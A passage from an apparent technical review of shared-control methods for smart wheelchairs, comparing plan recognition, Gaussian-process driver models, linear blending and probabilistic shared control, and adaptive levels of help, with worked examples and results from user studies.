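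Maximum a posteriori (MAP) selects the plan with the highest probability after all the signals so far. It stays with the left door, which has a probability of 0.94. But it ignores how close the runner-up is, so with two doors it would steer the second driver to the right even though the probabilities are 0.47 and 0.46.

The last rule selects an action instead of a plan. It treats the problem as a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a model of decisions in which the chooser cannot see the true state and has only probabilities for it. Here the hidden state is the driver's plan. The software gives each action a a cost C(a, i) under each plan i and looks for the action with the lowest expected cost:

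a* = argmin_a Σ_i b(i) · C(a, i)

With invented costs, the two-door case comes out like this:

| Action | Cost if left door | Cost if right door | Cost if straight on | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steer to the left door | 0 | 10 | 5 | 5.1 |
| Steer to the right door | 10 | 0 | 5 | 4.9 |
| Drive slowly ahead | 3 | 3 | 1 | 2.9 |

The software selects driving slowly ahead, although it is not the best action for either door. The same rule can also let the software help before it knows which door the driver wants. If both doors are on the left, for example, turning slightly left serves both plans.

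Leuven used a one-step, or greedy, version that counts only the immediate cost. A full POMDP would also count what the chair might learn by acting. For example, driving slowly for a few seconds would give the driver time to show which door she wants. This takes far more computation because the software must consider many possible futures. *A decision theoretic approach for the collaborative control of a smart wheelchair* also applies a POMDP, on a chair called SmartWheeler, and covers uncertainty about the command and the surroundings as well as the driver's intent. Experiments with eight users showed better usability and more efficient navigation.

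The action that the expected-cost rule picks depends heavily on how the costs are defined. If the cost is the squared difference between the chair's turning rate and the one each plan calls for, the best action is the probability-weighted average of those turning rates. With two doors on opposite sides, that average can steer the chair into a pillar between them, just as a linear blend can. The costs therefore have to include collisions, and someone has to decide how bad a wrong turn is compared with a slow ride.

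Demeester and colleagues report that, in earlier work with button interfaces, help based on plan recognition made driving more efficient and accurate. This supports estimating the driver's plan, but not any one of the three rules over the others. A later thesis from the group, *Probabilistic Human-Robot Navigation*, uses MAP as the strongest of three levels of help. The other two are ordinary collision avoidance and obstacle avoidance.

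Vanhooydonck, Demeester and colleagues (2010), in *Adaptable navigational assistance for intelligent wheelchairs*, add a separate decision about whether the driver needs help, because a driver whose plan is obvious may be carrying it out well without any. Their software adapts its estimates of both the driver's intention and the need for help to the individual.

### Fitting a model to one driver

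The simplest driver model is a rule that an engineer writes by hand. The thesis uses such a rule for the driver who cannot steer left. This kind of model needs no recorded driving, but few impairments are as easy to describe with a rule.

For less regular driving, the group turned to Gaussian processes, which use recorded examples to predict an output and its uncertainty. Hüntemann, Demeester and colleagues (2008), in *Online user modeling with Gaussian Processes for Bayesian plan recognition*, chose this method because it can fit any driving style and keep adapting while the person drives. It assumes that similar situations produce similar joystick signals, so it gives more weight to recorded examples that are closer to the present situation.

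Suppose the software has one example. The planned path lay 30 degrees to the left, and the driver pushed the joystick 12 degrees to the left. Let the similarity between two situations x and x′ be

k(x, x′) = 30² · exp[−(x − x′)² / (2 · 20²)]

and let the driver's pushes vary by about 10 degrees from one occasion to the next. The prediction for a new situation x is then

mean = 12 · k(x, 30) / (30² + 10²)

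variance = 30² − k(x, 30)² / (30² + 10²) + 10²

For another path 30 degrees to the left, the model predicts a push of 11 degrees to the left, give or take 14. For a path 30 degrees to the right, for which it has no data from this driver, it predicts about 0 degrees, give or take 32. This wide range is useful because it makes most joystick signals about equally likely, so the belief hardly changes when the software has little data on a manoeuvre.

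It also shows that the recordings used for the model must cover the manoeuvres the driver will want help with, and more than once if the driver's movements vary a lot. An hour of driving straight along corridors would be little help in modelling how someone enters a lift.

Too many examples slow the model down. The calculations for an exact Gaussian process grow with the cube of the number of examples, and the software must run the model for every candidate plan at every update. Huntemann, Demeester and Vander Poorten (2018), in *User-specific Gaussian Process Model of Wheelchair Drivers with a Haptic Joystick Interface*, used an approximation that needs fewer calculations and ran it in parallel on a graphics processor. This allowed 40 evaluations a second, and the navigation help needed only 5.

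Each example must also include the driver's plan at the time. The researchers knew the plan in the 2009 experiment because a simulator chose the goal and drew a line to it, but nobody records it in everyday driving. The thesis partly addresses this problem with expectation maximisation, which alternates between estimating the unrecorded plans and refitting the model's parameters to those estimates.

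Carrying the belief from one step to the next is also harder without a map, because the chair generates a new set of short trajectories at every step and no label links them to earlier ones. The method in the thesis uses distance, giving a higher probability to candidate plans close to the path the chair actually drove.

### Tests with individual drivers

The Leuven tests were mostly case studies. In *Bayesian plan recognition and shared control under uncertainty* (2007), Hüntemann, Demeester and colleagues report encouraging results on the group's wheelchair, Sharioto, with a user who could not steer left. According to the thesis, such a driver could reach goals on her left when she intended to. The thesis also concludes that driver and chair must be able to communicate both ways when they disagree. A chair that turns left when the driver pushes right will seem broken to her unless she knows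 what it has inferred.

The papers of 2008 and 2018 each test the Gaussian process on one driver with spasticity, possibly the same person. The thesis describes a woman with spastic quadriplegia, in which stiff, involuntarily contracting muscles affect all four limbs, and uses her recorded driving to recognise her plans. These cases show that the method can work for someone who has a severe impairment, but not how often it would be right for other people or how much better her own model was than a typical one.

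Demeester and colleagues' 2009 experiment also had one user, but its interface was even less reliable. The user wore a cap with 64 electrodes and steered a simulated wheelchair by performing mental tasks, such as preparing to move the left hand or doing arithmetic. Twice a second, the interface classified the brain signals as a command to turn left or right by 0.1 radians or to move forward 0.2 m. At that rate, a quarter turn takes about eight seconds even if every classification is correct.

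The interface gave a probability for each command, and the chair executed the most probable one. The plan recognition used all the probabilities. Suppose a reading is 60 percent left, 30 percent forward and 10 percent right. In the corridor example with the typical driver, these signals on their own would put the left door at 0.875, 0.238 and 0.333, so the new belief is

0.6 × 0.875 + 0.3 × 0.238 + 0.1 × 0.333 ≈ 0.63

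instead of the 0.875 that would follow from taking "left" as certain.

The simulator had 24 possible goals, all known to the software, and counted one as reached when the chair came within half a metre. Demeester and colleagues call the plan recognition "acceptable" and give no percentage. Near the goal, the software estimated the true plan rather well. Further away, it gave high probability either to the true goal or to some of its neighbours, which is often sufficient to begin turning in the right direction. The user could reach the goals alone, though not smoothly. The chair gave no help in this test, so Demeester and colleagues could only predict the benefit of acting on the estimates.

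All of this takes the surroundings as known, but sensors make mistakes too. The European project RADHAR set out to combine uncertainty about the surroundings with uncertainty in the driver's steering, according to *Intelligent Robotic wheelchair*, the EU's description of the project on CORDIS.

### Robot Trajectron V2

A newer system from KU Leuven learns likely plans from examples instead of generating them with a planner. Song, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Robot Trajectron V2*, write its core as

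p(i | u, c) ∝ p(u | i) · p(i | c)

where i is the motion the user intends, u is the current command, and c is the context: the path so far, the obstacles and the possible goals. A neural network supplies p(i | c). It predicts several ways in which the path might continue, such as left or right around an obstacle, each with a probability and a spread.

The user's command changes this prediction twice. First, it raises the probability of the continuations that fit it. Then it shifts the motion within each continuation from the predicted value μ to

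μ + K(u − μ), with K = σ²_prediction / (σ²_prediction + σ²_interface)

This is a linear blend in which the software's share α is 1 − K. Suppose the network predicts a sideways speed of 0.5 m/s with a variance of 0.04, and the user commands 0.1 m/s. With an accurate joystick (variance 0.01), α is 0.2 and the result is 0.18 m/s. With a noisy brain interface (variance 0.16), α is 0.8 and the result is 0.42 m/s. The software blends the command with each continuation separately, so it does not average a left turn and a right turn into a path that hits the post between them. A final search looks for the most probable collision-free sequence of motions, so a single calculation covers intent inference, planning and blending.

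Training took far more data than one wheelchair user could provide. Song and colleagues generated a million simulated trajectories with a route planner and trained the network on 900,000 of them. A network that only imitated these trajectories reached a goal in 28 percent of simulated runs. Rewarding it for imagined paths that reached a goal, penalising it for collisions and refining the training raised this to 93 percent. Adding the final search for collision-free motions raised it to 100 percent.

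Twenty-six novices aged 18 to 40 then used a keyboard to steer a virtual robot past obstacles, with 20 trials per method. The robot could move in any direction without turning first, which a standard wheelchair cannot do.

| Outcome | No help | Weighted pull towards all goals | Robot Trajectron V2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reached the goal | 94.6% | 94.2% | 97.3% |
| Collided | 5.4% | 5.8% | 0% |
| Did not finish | 0% | 0% | 2.7% |

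Robot Trajectron V2 was also significantly faster than either alternative. Nineteen people preferred it, six preferred no help, and one preferred the weighted pull. The weighted pull estimated a probability for each goal and drew the robot towards all of them in proportion, while a potential field pushed it away from obstacles. This method sometimes pulled the robot to the wrong goal or held it there, and people felt less safe with it than with no help, although they collided about as often. These results suggest that averaging over goals can be risky, but they don't fairly test Leuven's expected-cost rule, which can reject an average that leads to trouble.

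The unfinished trials show a weakness of learned plans. Some users wanted to pass an obstacle on a side to which the network gave a low probability, and it overrode them. Others got stuck near a goal they didn't want. Song and colleagues blame the training data, which came from a route planner rather than the users. They suggest training on each user's own driving, but that would require the large personal data set they could not collect for this study.

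They also tested two monkeys that steered through electrodes implanted in the brain, after training the software further on 2,225 of the monkeys' own successful trajectories. With a fixed obstacle in the way, the monkeys reached the target in 71.5 percent of trials with help and 42.0 percent without. When the obstacle appeared halfway, one monkey succeeded in 79.4 percent with help and 57.1 percent without, although help lowered its success when the target moved. The software also took full control for 150 milliseconds whenever a command was about to cause a collision. A safeguard that did not infer plans could have done the same, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from recognising what the monkeys wanted.

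## Linear blending compared with probabilistic shared control

Robot Trajectron V2, CARMEN and the Imperial chair all average the user's command with one from the software, but they set the weights differently. In *A Policy Blending Formalism for Shared Control*, Dragan and Srinivasa (2013) propose blending as a common form for many kinds of shared control. They worked with people steering a robot arm remotely.

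Dragan and Srinivasa divide assistance into two problems: predicting what the user wants, and deciding how much weight to give that prediction against the user's input. Many existing systems can be described as linear blends of the user's and the software's commands, where α is the weight on the software's command. In a system that switches between driver and software, α jumps between 0 and 1. In a veto, α is 1 and the software's command is zero. Designers can combine almost any planner with any interface and adjust only α, but the formula doesn't determine what α should be. Dragan and Srinivasa's user study suggests that it should depend on the robot's confidence in itself and in the user, and should differ between users.

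Blending is still widespread. In *Shared Control/Autonomy*, Hagenow, Selvaggio and colleagues (2026) reviewed 195 papers from 2020 to 2024 and found that 32 blended the two inputs, making blending the second most common method after optimisation (41 papers). *BlenDAgger* (2026) applies the same formula to robot training, blending a person's corrections with the action the robot was about to take.

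Pete Trautman, an engineer at Galois, is the main critic of the formula. In *Assistive Planning in Complex, Dynamic Environments* (2015), he quotes Dragan and Srinivasa's description of linear blending as a "common lens across a wide range of literature", then argues that the form itself is too restrictive. Whatever the value of α, the blended command lies on the straight line between the driver's command and the software's, and most of that line can be dangerous even if both ends are safe.

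### How two safe commands make an unsafe one

Suppose a post stands directly in front of the chair. The driver steers to pass it on the left, while the planner, which rates the right-hand route slightly better, steers to pass it on the right. The chair is 0.6 m wide and the post 0.2 m, so their centres must stay at least 0.4 m apart. Either command on its own would leave 0.6 m between them. If both turns are gentle and the speeds are equal, the blended command takes the chair past the post at a distance of about

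0.6·(1 − 2α) metres to the left

| Software's share α | Where the chair's centre passes | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.48 m to the left | Clears the post on the driver's side |
| 0.3 | 0.24 m to the left | Hits the post |
| 0.5 | Straight at the post | Hits the post |
| 0.7 | 0.24 m to the right | Hits the post |
| 0.9 | 0.48 m to the right | Clears the post on the planner's side |

Any α between 1/6 and 5/6 causes a collision. Below that range the driver gets hardly any help, and above it the software overrides the driver's good choice. Trautman describes the same three outcomes and asks what rule for setting the weights could avoid them all.

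The average of two safe commands is also safe when the set of safe commands is convex, meaning that the straight line between any two of them stays inside the set. An obstacle that can be passed on either side makes the set nonconvex, so averaging a safe command to go left with a safe command to go right can steer the wheelchair into the obstacle. *A Safety-Aware Shared Autonomy Framework with BarrierIK Using Control Barrier Functions* (2026), a paper on robot arms, makes the same criticism but lists linear blending among the most widely used methods.

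A safeguard underneath the blend can prevent the collision by stopping the chair in front of the post. Trautman (2017), in *Breaking the Human-Robot Deadlock*, calls this an unnecessary deadlock. Stopping is much better than colliding, but a driver who was steering safely now has to get the chair moving again. The deadlock may be brief, because another push from the driver could bring the chair far enough left for the planner to choose that side too.

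Safeguards can also block a driver who knows something the sensors cannot detect. In *Generalized Shared Control versus Classical Shared Control*, Trautman (2016) imagines a robot behind a crowd that is waiting for a lift. The operator hears that the lift is coming, expects the crowd to clear, and steers straight ahead towards a service lift beyond. A safeguard ignores the command because people are in the way, so the robot creeps along the wall and gets caught among them as they board. Trautman's method would keep the route through the crowd as an unlikely option and take it once the operator asked for it. The operator in this thought experiment is right about the lift, but if she had misheard, it would be better for the robot to wait.

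Some systems handle conflicts by returning control to the driver when the angle between the driver's command and the software's exceeds a threshold. Song and colleagues object that a large angle doesn't prove that the driver has changed plans, since a tremor or a noisy interface can also produce a large angle.

### Linear blending as a special case

Trautman replaces the weight with a joint probability distribution over what the driver wants and what the chair could do. With h for a path the driver may want and r for a path the chair could take, it has the form

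p(h, r) ∝ ψ(h, r) · p_driver(h) · p_planner(r), with ψ(h, r) = exp[−(h − r)²/(2γ)]

The driver model p_driver gives the probability of each path the driver might want, given the input so far. The planner model p_planner gives high values to safe, efficient paths. The agreement term ψ is 1 when the driver's path and the chair's path r coincide, and falls as they move apart, quickly if the agreement parameter γ is small and slowly if it is large. The software searches for the most probable pair of paths and sends the motors the next step of r. In the full version, the planner model also includes how people nearby are likely to move and how they and the chair make way for each other.

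Linear blending follows if each model has a single Gaussian peak, the familiar bell curve. Let the planner's peak have its centre at u_software and a variance of σ². Let the driver's peak be so narrow that the joystick command counts as exactly what the driver wants, so that h = u_driver. The best r is then the one that maximises

exp[−(r − u_driver)²/(2γ)] · exp[−(r − u_software)²/(2σ²)]

which is the same as minimising

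(r − u_driver)²/γ + (r − u_software)²/σ²

Setting the derivative to zero gives

r = [σ²/(σ² + γ)]·u_driver + [γ/(σ² + γ)]·u_software

This is a linear blend with α = γ/(σ² + γ). If γ is 1 and σ² is 3, the driver's weight is 3/(3 + 1) = 0.75 and α is 0.25. If the planner becomes more certain and σ² drops to 1, the driver's weight falls to 0.5.

The driver's peak can also have its own variance, s², which adds to γ, so the driver's weight becomes σ²/(σ² + γ + s²). With s² = 2 and the original values for the other terms, the weight is 3/6 = 0.5. A less precise interface therefore shifts authority to the software, as in Robot Trajectron V2.

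The derivation gives α a meaning, because the weights follow from how certain the planner is and how closely it has to follow the driver. Trautman complains that much of the literature instead offers new ways to set the weights, based on criteria ranging from smoothness to the operator's reliability. The method still requires someone to choose γ by hand.

### Keeping both sides of the post open

The method differs from linear blending once a model has more than one peak. In the example with the post, let the planner consider both sides and give the right a weight of 0.6 and the left 0.4. Each peak lies 0.6 m from the post and has a variance of 0.02, and γ is 0.08. The score for each side is its weight multiplied by

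exp[−D²/(2(γ + σ²))]

where D is the distance between the driver's path and that peak. For a driver who steers 0.6 m to the left, the left scores 0.4 × 1 = 0.4. The right scores 0.6 × exp(−7.2), or about 0.0004. The chair passes on the left, as the driver wanted, even though the planner slightly preferred the right.

With the same numbers, linear blending uses only the planner's top-ranked route, which passes the post on the right. Here α is 0.08/0.10 = 0.8, so the chair passes 0.36 m to the right of the post, which is 4 cm too close.

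The model of the driver can have several peaks too, as when an unsteady push could be aimed at either of two doors. Three likely intentions and five possible routes make 15 pairs to compare. Trautman shows in his 2017 paper that most of these pairs have negligible weight, and that the number that matter is the number of peaks in the model with fewer peaks, here three. This makes the method fast enough to be practical. The Leuven software also keeps several plans open, but Trautman objects that its POMDP rule chooses only the chair's next step, in one application from just nine directions. He considers this approach unworkable in a crowd.

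Having several peaks does not by itself guarantee safety. Suppose the driver steers straight at the post. Both sides are equally far from the driver's path, so the chair goes right, the side the planner prefers. Within that peak, however, the result is an average of the driver's path and the planner's. With γ at 0.08, the chair passes at 0.48 m and clears the post, but with γ at 0.02, the driver's path gets half the weight and the chair hits the post at 0.3 m. Trautman avoids this by assuming that the peaks are narrow, since a wide one would include unsafe paths. A real chair would need to rule out unsafe commands explicitly.

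### What the theorem proves

The central theorem in Trautman's 2015 paper is that linear blending is suboptimal if either model has several peaks. Optimality here combines safety, efficiency and agreement with the driver. In the proof, each model is a weighted sum of Gaussian peaks. Linear blending uses only the highest peak of each sum, so its result is not in general the most probable pair under the full distribution. The theorem holds for any definition of agreement.

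The theorem assumes that the joint distribution is the right measure of good driving. A method that maximises this distribution will score at least as well on it as any other. The theorem also assumes that the models are accurate and that the planner's peaks are all safe. If the software has a poor model of the driver, the most probable pair may be a poor choice, just as a poor driver model misled the Leuven software.

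The theorem also does not show how large or frequent the loss is. Trautman concedes that linear blending is optimal when the highest peaks lie close together, but he considers this the exception in scenes with many possible routes. For wheelchairs it may well be common, because a driver and a planner facing the same doorway will often choose nearly the same path.

Trautman also objects to systems that predict the driver's goal, plan a path to it and then blend that path with the driver's command, because they use the same evidence twice. A swerve to the left can make the software choose the left-hand door as the goal, and the same swerve then pulls the blended command further left. He proposes instead to sample many possible driver paths, work out what the planner would do given each one, and weight those predictions by how probable the paths are. His argument shows that this kind of blending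 is statistically inconsistent, but not that it makes people drive worse.

The paper contains no experiment, and Trautman acknowledges that it is still an open question whether the method is viable. He had earlier tested the crowd model on robots without a human operator, and he reports a threefold improvement in safety and efficiency over nearly all other methods. That result supports the planner's part of the distribution, but not the driver model or the agreement term.

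### The test at University College London

Trautman then joined a group at University College London (UCL) that included Tom Carlson, one of the designers of the Imperial chair. In *Comparing shared control approaches for alternative interfaces*, Ezeh, Trautman and colleagues (2017) tested a practical version of the method on a simulated wheelchair. They recruited 13 able-bodied people aged 23 to 30. Three could not finish the course with the sip-and-puff switch, so the analysis covers the other ten.

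Each person sat in a real but stationary wheelchair and drove a virtual one through a corridor with several tight places, an open area and a narrow doorway. They drove three times with each of a joystick, a head array and a sip-and-puff switch: once with no help, once with linear blending and once with probabilistic shared control. The order of the nine runs varied. Each run lasted about five minutes and followed up to ten minutes of practice.

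Both kinds of help used a version of the dynamic window planner that could also reverse. Its target was always a point one metre away in the direction the driver was indicating. For the linear blend, the software's share was

α = exp(−C · clearance)

where clearance runs from 0 to 1. With C = 5, a value chosen for illustration, α is 0.08 when the clearance is half its maximum and 0.61 when it is a tenth. The researchers set C so that the planner had nearly all the control close to obstacles.

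Under probabilistic shared control, the software scored every command the planner classed as safe and chose the one with the highest joint probability. It took joystick commands literally. The head array and the sip-and-puff switch can indicate only eight directions, so the software treated a turning command from either as the centre of a range of turns the driver might want. The range was wider for the sip-and-puff switch. The software took commands to go straight literally on all three interfaces, because applying a range to them had made the chair turn when people clearly wanted to go straight.

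| Interface | Mean collisions, no help | Probabilistic | Linear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sip-and-puff switch | 29.0 (±22.5) | 5.4 (±3.5) | 9.4 (±14.1) |
| Head array | 8.55 (±8.09) | 2.20 (±1.32) | 1.33 (±0.71) |
| Joystick | No significant improvement | | |

Linear blending and probabilistic shared control both significantly reduced collisions when people drove with the sip-and-puff switch or the head array. Ezeh and colleagues report no significant difference between them on either interface. They think the joystick left little room for improvement because able-bodied people already found it adequate.

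The sip-and-puff result favours the probabilistic method, but a spread of 14.1 around a mean of 9.4 suggests that a few people accounted for many of the collisions. Nine drivers with 5 collisions each and one with 50 would produce almost the same figures. The advantage could therefore depend on one or two drivers who did badly with linear blending. Preventing such cases would be valuable, but ten people are too few to show that the method does so reliably. Samples this small are normal in the field, and the median user study in the review by Hagenow and colleagues had ten participants. The UCL analysis also excluded the three people who struggled most with the sip-and-puff switch, although such drivers may have the greatest need for help.

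With the head array, drivers preferred linear blending to both probabilistic shared control and no help. They agreed more strongly that they had quickly become skilful with it and were satisfied with it. It also shortened their route significantly, from about 72 m to 65 m. Ezeh and colleagues suggest that linear blending was easier to learn because it restricted the chair's motion less. With the sip-and-puff switch, drivers rated probabilistic shared control as significantly more useful than no help, and their preference for linear blending fell between the two. Neither method significantly changed perceived workload or the time taken on any interface.

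### Why the advantage was small

The experiment rarely created the conflict that Trautman's theory addresses. The planner's target lay in the driver's chosen direction, so if the driver pushed to the left of a post, the planner would usually prefer the left too. The linear blend also gave the planner nearly all the control close to obstacles, which kept α above the range where averaging is most dangerous. Giving the planner that much control would normally mean overriding the driver, but here the planner was already following the driver's direction.

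The course probably also offered few choices of route, since a tight corridor or a single doorway usually leaves only one way through. A harder test would use obstacles that people can pass on either side and a planner that chooses a side without using the joystick input.

The UCL version was also much simpler than the theory. Its driver model had a single peak around the current command and ignored everything the driver had done before. Song and colleagues criticise this for leaving out the different routes a driver might have in mind. The planner could still rate several safe commands highly, but the software could not represent a driver who might want either of two doors.

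Any real advantage with the sip-and-puff switch may therefore have come from the width of the driver's peak rather than the number of peaks. The software could replace a crude turning command with a gentler turn that was still close to it. The formula with s² suggests that linear blending could get some of this benefit by raising α whenever the driver gives a turning command through an imprecise interface. The UCL group did not test that version.

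Collisions still occurred because the planner sometimes classified unsafe commands as safe. Ezeh and colleagues attribute this to the map, an occupancy grid whose squares were about as large as the clearance the chair needed in the tightest places. There, an error of one square can make a path look clear when the chair will scrape the wall. Probabilistic shared control always sends the motors a command from the planner, so it is only as safe as the planner. A finer grid would probably have helped both methods, though it would have required more computation.

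### Further tests

A companion study by the same group gives the probabilistic method stronger support. In *Probabilistic vs linear blending approaches to shared control for wheelchair driving*, Ezeh, Trautman and colleagues (2017) found that it was safer than linear blending, particularly for novices. This fits the idea that modelling uncertainty matters most when drivers' commands are a poor guide to what they want. The later simulator version used an improved planner for both methods, which may have helped linear blending catch up.

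The group also planned to measure how wheelchair users drive with different interfaces, then add sensors step by step to make up for the difficulties, according to the UK Health Research Authority's record of the *Smart Wheelchair Study*. Ezeh's thesis on *shared control for wheelchair interfaces* reports several experiments with end users, in simulation and in the real world, and concludes that probabilistic shared control is safer than linear blending for difficult tasks and hard-to-use interfaces. This evidence is more relevant than the simulator test with able-bodied drivers, and the conclusion is narrower than Trautman's theorem, which applies to any interface.

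Optimisation can also avoid unsafe averages. Jabbour, Vulliez and colleagues (2026), in *A Model Predictive Control Approach To Blending In Shared Control*, repeatedly compute a short stretch of blended motion that the robot can carry out within its constraints. Thirteen people used the method to pick up and place objects with a remotely controlled robot. It outperformed both linear blending and unassisted control on safety, performance and comfort, without using a model with several peaks. The CoNav chair applies the same idea when it searches for commands that stay in free space.

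## Changing the amount of help with skill, fatigue and performance

Most of the rules described so far contain a number that somebody has to choose, such as CARMEN's k or the agreement parameter γ in Trautman's method. One value won't suit every driver, or even the same driver all day, so some designers let the software adjust it. The software can compare the driver with a fixed profile of driving skill, look for signs of fatigue building up over hours, or track the driver's performance over the last few seconds.

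### How fast the help should change

Measures of performance fluctuate, so designers usually smooth them. A simple way is to update the level of help L at every step:

L_new = a·L_old + (1 − a)·m

Here m is the measured need for help, from 0 to 1, and a determines how much of the old level carries over. Suppose the software updates the level ten times a second, and a driver struggles in a doorway for three seconds (m = 1), then drives on without difficulty (m = 0). The last column of the table instead covers a borderline driver whose m flips between 0 and 1 every half second.

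| a | Help after 0.5 s of trouble | Help after 3 s of trouble | Help 3 s after the doorway | Range for the borderline driver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.03–0.97 |
| 0.9 | 0.41 | 0.96 | 0.04 | 0.37–0.63 |
| 0.99 | 0.05 | 0.26 | 0.19 | 0.49–0.51 |

With a = 0.5, help arrives almost at once, but the chair is unpredictable for the borderline driver. If L is the software's share α, and the driver pushes straight ahead while the software proposes a left turn of 0.4 rad/s, the turning rate swings between 0.01 and 0.39 rad/s every second, even though the driver's hand has not moved. With a = 0.99, the ride is steady, but help reaches only a quarter of its full strength before the driver is through the door, and most of that help remains three seconds later.

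### A benchmark for each situation

Under CARMEN's original weighting, one careless push could immediately change how authority was divided. In *Reactive adapted assistance for wheelchair navigation based on a standard skill profile*, Fdez-Carmona, Urdiales and Sandoval object that the weighting responded to isolated commands instead of to the driver. Their alternative compares the driver with a profile of how people ordinarily drive.

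To build the profile, the team spent three years recording more than 80 volunteers, most of them patients at the hospital in Rome, as they drove indoors without help. The software sorted the recorded moments into 32 local situations by nearby obstacles and the direction of the next target. For each situation, it averaged the commands people had given, with more weight on the efficient ones. The resulting typical commands range in efficiency from 36 to 99 percent.

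When someone drives, the software finds the matching situation and compares the driver's efficiency with the typical one. If they are equal, the driver's factor k is 0.5, and if the driver does worse, k falls. The published curve is not a straight line, but a straight line shows the effect:

k = 0.5 + 0.5·(η_driver − η_typical)

Suppose the driver's command has an efficiency of 0.5 and the software's has an efficiency of 0.7. In a tight spot where the typical efficiency is also 0.5, k stays at 0.5 and the software's share α is 0.58. In an open corridor where the typical efficiency is 0.9, k falls to 0.3 and α rises to 0.77. A driver with low efficiency therefore gets extra help only where most people do better.

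The benchmark stays fixed, but the driver's side of the comparison still changes with every command, so the profile does not rule out abrupt changes. Fdez-Carmona and colleagues did find that the level of help changed less often along the route. They compared a fixed k with the variable one for nine patients, with these averages:

| Measure | k fixed at 0.5 | Variable k |
|---|---|---|
| Efficiency of the combined command | 35% | 65% |
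| Time to finish | 132 s | 52 s |
| Software's contribution | 67% | 55% |
| Disagreement between driver's and executed command | 15% | 1% |

These gains are surprisingly large, given that each patient's average k stayed between 0.40 and 0.53. One man with good cognition had fought the chair under the fixed setting. With the variable k, his time fell from 190 to 45 s and his disagreement from 21.5 to 0.8 percent, although his average k was 0.53. Either the timing of help matters a great deal, or something else differed between the runs. Practice may explain part of the gains, since the paper does not give the order of the two conditions. But the paper also labels one set of help figures "emulations", which suggests that some runs used emulated drivers like those in Fernández Carmona's thesis, and practice cannot explain the gains in those runs.

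*On the Construction of a Skill-Based Wheelchair Navigation Profile* (Urdiales et al., 2013) reports a successful test of profile-based sharing with 18 people who had had a stroke. The method can also build an individual's profile as they drive, which would show where they regularly need help.

### Good days and bad days

A benchmark built over years does not show how a driver feels today. Gillham, Pepper and colleagues (2018), in *Feature determination from powered wheelchair user joystick input characteristics*, asked powered-wheelchair users to count their collisions on a day they considered good and a day they considered bad. Eleven of the nearly 70 people who received the questionnaire replied.

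Accidental collisions rose from 90 on good days to 136 on bad days, and the number of times drivers had to back up and line up again rose from 37 to 87. These figures understate the change, because two of the eleven drivers could not drive at all on a bad day. Average fatigue rose from 2.2 to 4.3, on a scale where 5 means being unable to function without assistance.

Two other drivers used a chair that recorded their joystick movements, and they pressed a button whenever they hit something. One had about 3 accidental collisions per hour of driving on the first day, 20 on the second and 14 on the third. A level of help chosen on the first day could have been much too low on the second.

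Gillham and colleagues propose detecting such changes from the frequency of any tremor, the smoothness and range of joystick movements, the distance to obstacles, and the proportion of time the chair is moving. The software would respond in stages, first rescaling the joystick, then adding collision avoidance, then helping with steering, and finally treating the joystick as a set of switches.

If a tired driver can push the joystick only 60 percent of the way, the software can rescale the input so that this position means full speed and a 30 percent push gives half speed. However, rescaling also magnifies any tremor by two thirds unless the software filters the tremor out.

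These signals are hard to interpret because fatigue is only one possible cause. On Gillham and colleagues' test course, the most noticeable tremor came from two student nurses without disabilities, who had never driven a powered wheelchair and were very nervous. Joystick patterns also differed between the course and everyday driving. An adaptive chair would have to distinguish a tired driver from one who is nervous or in a cramped room. The researchers had not yet built a chair that acts on these signals.

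### Following performance from moment to moment

At EPFL, a technical university in Lausanne, Carlson and colleagues based the level of help on three measures of recent driving: the number of commands per metre, the fraction of commands that the software had to block, and the ratio of time standing still to time moving. A weighted sum of these gives μ, the momentary need for help. Ten times a second, the software updates the level of help A, which cannot exceed 1:

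A_new = 0.99·A_old + 0.1·μ

The measurement has ten times as much weight here as in the smoothing formula with a = 0.99. A driver in constant trouble (μ = 1) therefore gets full help in about a second, but once the trouble ends, the help takes seven seconds to fall by half. This asymmetry is sensible if late help is worse than unnecessary help. The extra weight also means that a steady μ of only 0.1 is enough to produce full help. The three measures covered everything since the start of the run, so μ became slower to change as the run went on.

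The level A sets how strongly the controller turns and slows the robot in response to obstacles. When A is zero, the controller only blocks commands that would cause a collision, as a simple safeguard would. Eighteen people steered a simulated robot to four targets with this controller and with the simple safeguard, in balanced order. On two of the four legs, they also had to use a mouse to click on virtual rats.

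With adaptive help, the median time fell from 537 to 464 s and the median number of commands from 615 to 492. People also reported a lower workload, and most preferred the adaptive controller. The median level of help was 0.69 when people were only driving, and individual averages ranged from 0.35 to 0.91, so the controller distinguished between drivers. The median rose to 0.985 when they were also chasing rats.

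Carlson and colleagues credit the adaptation for this popularity, noting that people on the whole had preferred to drive the Imperial chair without help. The experiment can't confirm this because it didn't test the same help at a fixed level. For distracted drivers, the controller was so close to its maximum setting of 1 that fixing it there might have worked just as well.

A biometric version of CARMEN used the driver's pulse as a sign of anxiety. Fernández-Carmona and colleagues had got two patients through a difficult door by lowering k to 0.25, but they did not want to take away that much control unless it was necessary. They proposed setting k beforehand from the patient's cognitive score, then lowering it when the pulse entered that person's high range and raising it again when the pulse returned to normal.

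Five healthy people tested the pulse rule by steering a small laboratory robot from a computer. For three of them, k switched between 0.5 and 0.25, and for the other two between 0.75 and 0.5. The combined commands were 73 to 76 percent efficient in the first group and 67 to 70 percent in the second, mostly because the planner scored better than people did and had more weight in the first group. The participants knew that their control depended on how well they drove, which made them more attentive but also more nervous. A rule like this can therefore make drivers anxious and then take control away from them because they are anxious. The researchers concluded that pulse alone could not establish whether someone was stressed, and began testing skin conductivity. They had not yet tried the pulse rule on patients.

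### Learning the level over repeated drives

*Shared Control of an Electric Wheelchair Considering Physical Functions and Driving Motivation*, by Lele Xi and Motoki Shino of the University of Tokyo, uses reinforcement learning, in which software tries different actions and learns to favour those that earn more reward. Each action sets two weights for the driver's input, one for speed and one for turning, because a person may manage one much better than the other. The reward increases as the chair gets safely closer to the goal, and decreases with collisions and abrupt changes of speed. It also decreases in proportion to the software's share of control, which is meant to keep drivers motivated by making the software use their input wherever it can.

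The software learns separate weights for each place and rough heading on a course. Its weights settled after about ten simulated runs when the floor was divided into 20 cm squares. They took more than 30 runs to settle with 10 cm squares, and had not settled after 50 with 30 cm squares. The weights in use can change as soon as the chair enters a new square, but the weights learned for any one square change only over repeated runs. This method could suit a regular trip from bedroom to bathroom better than a visit to an unfamiliar building.

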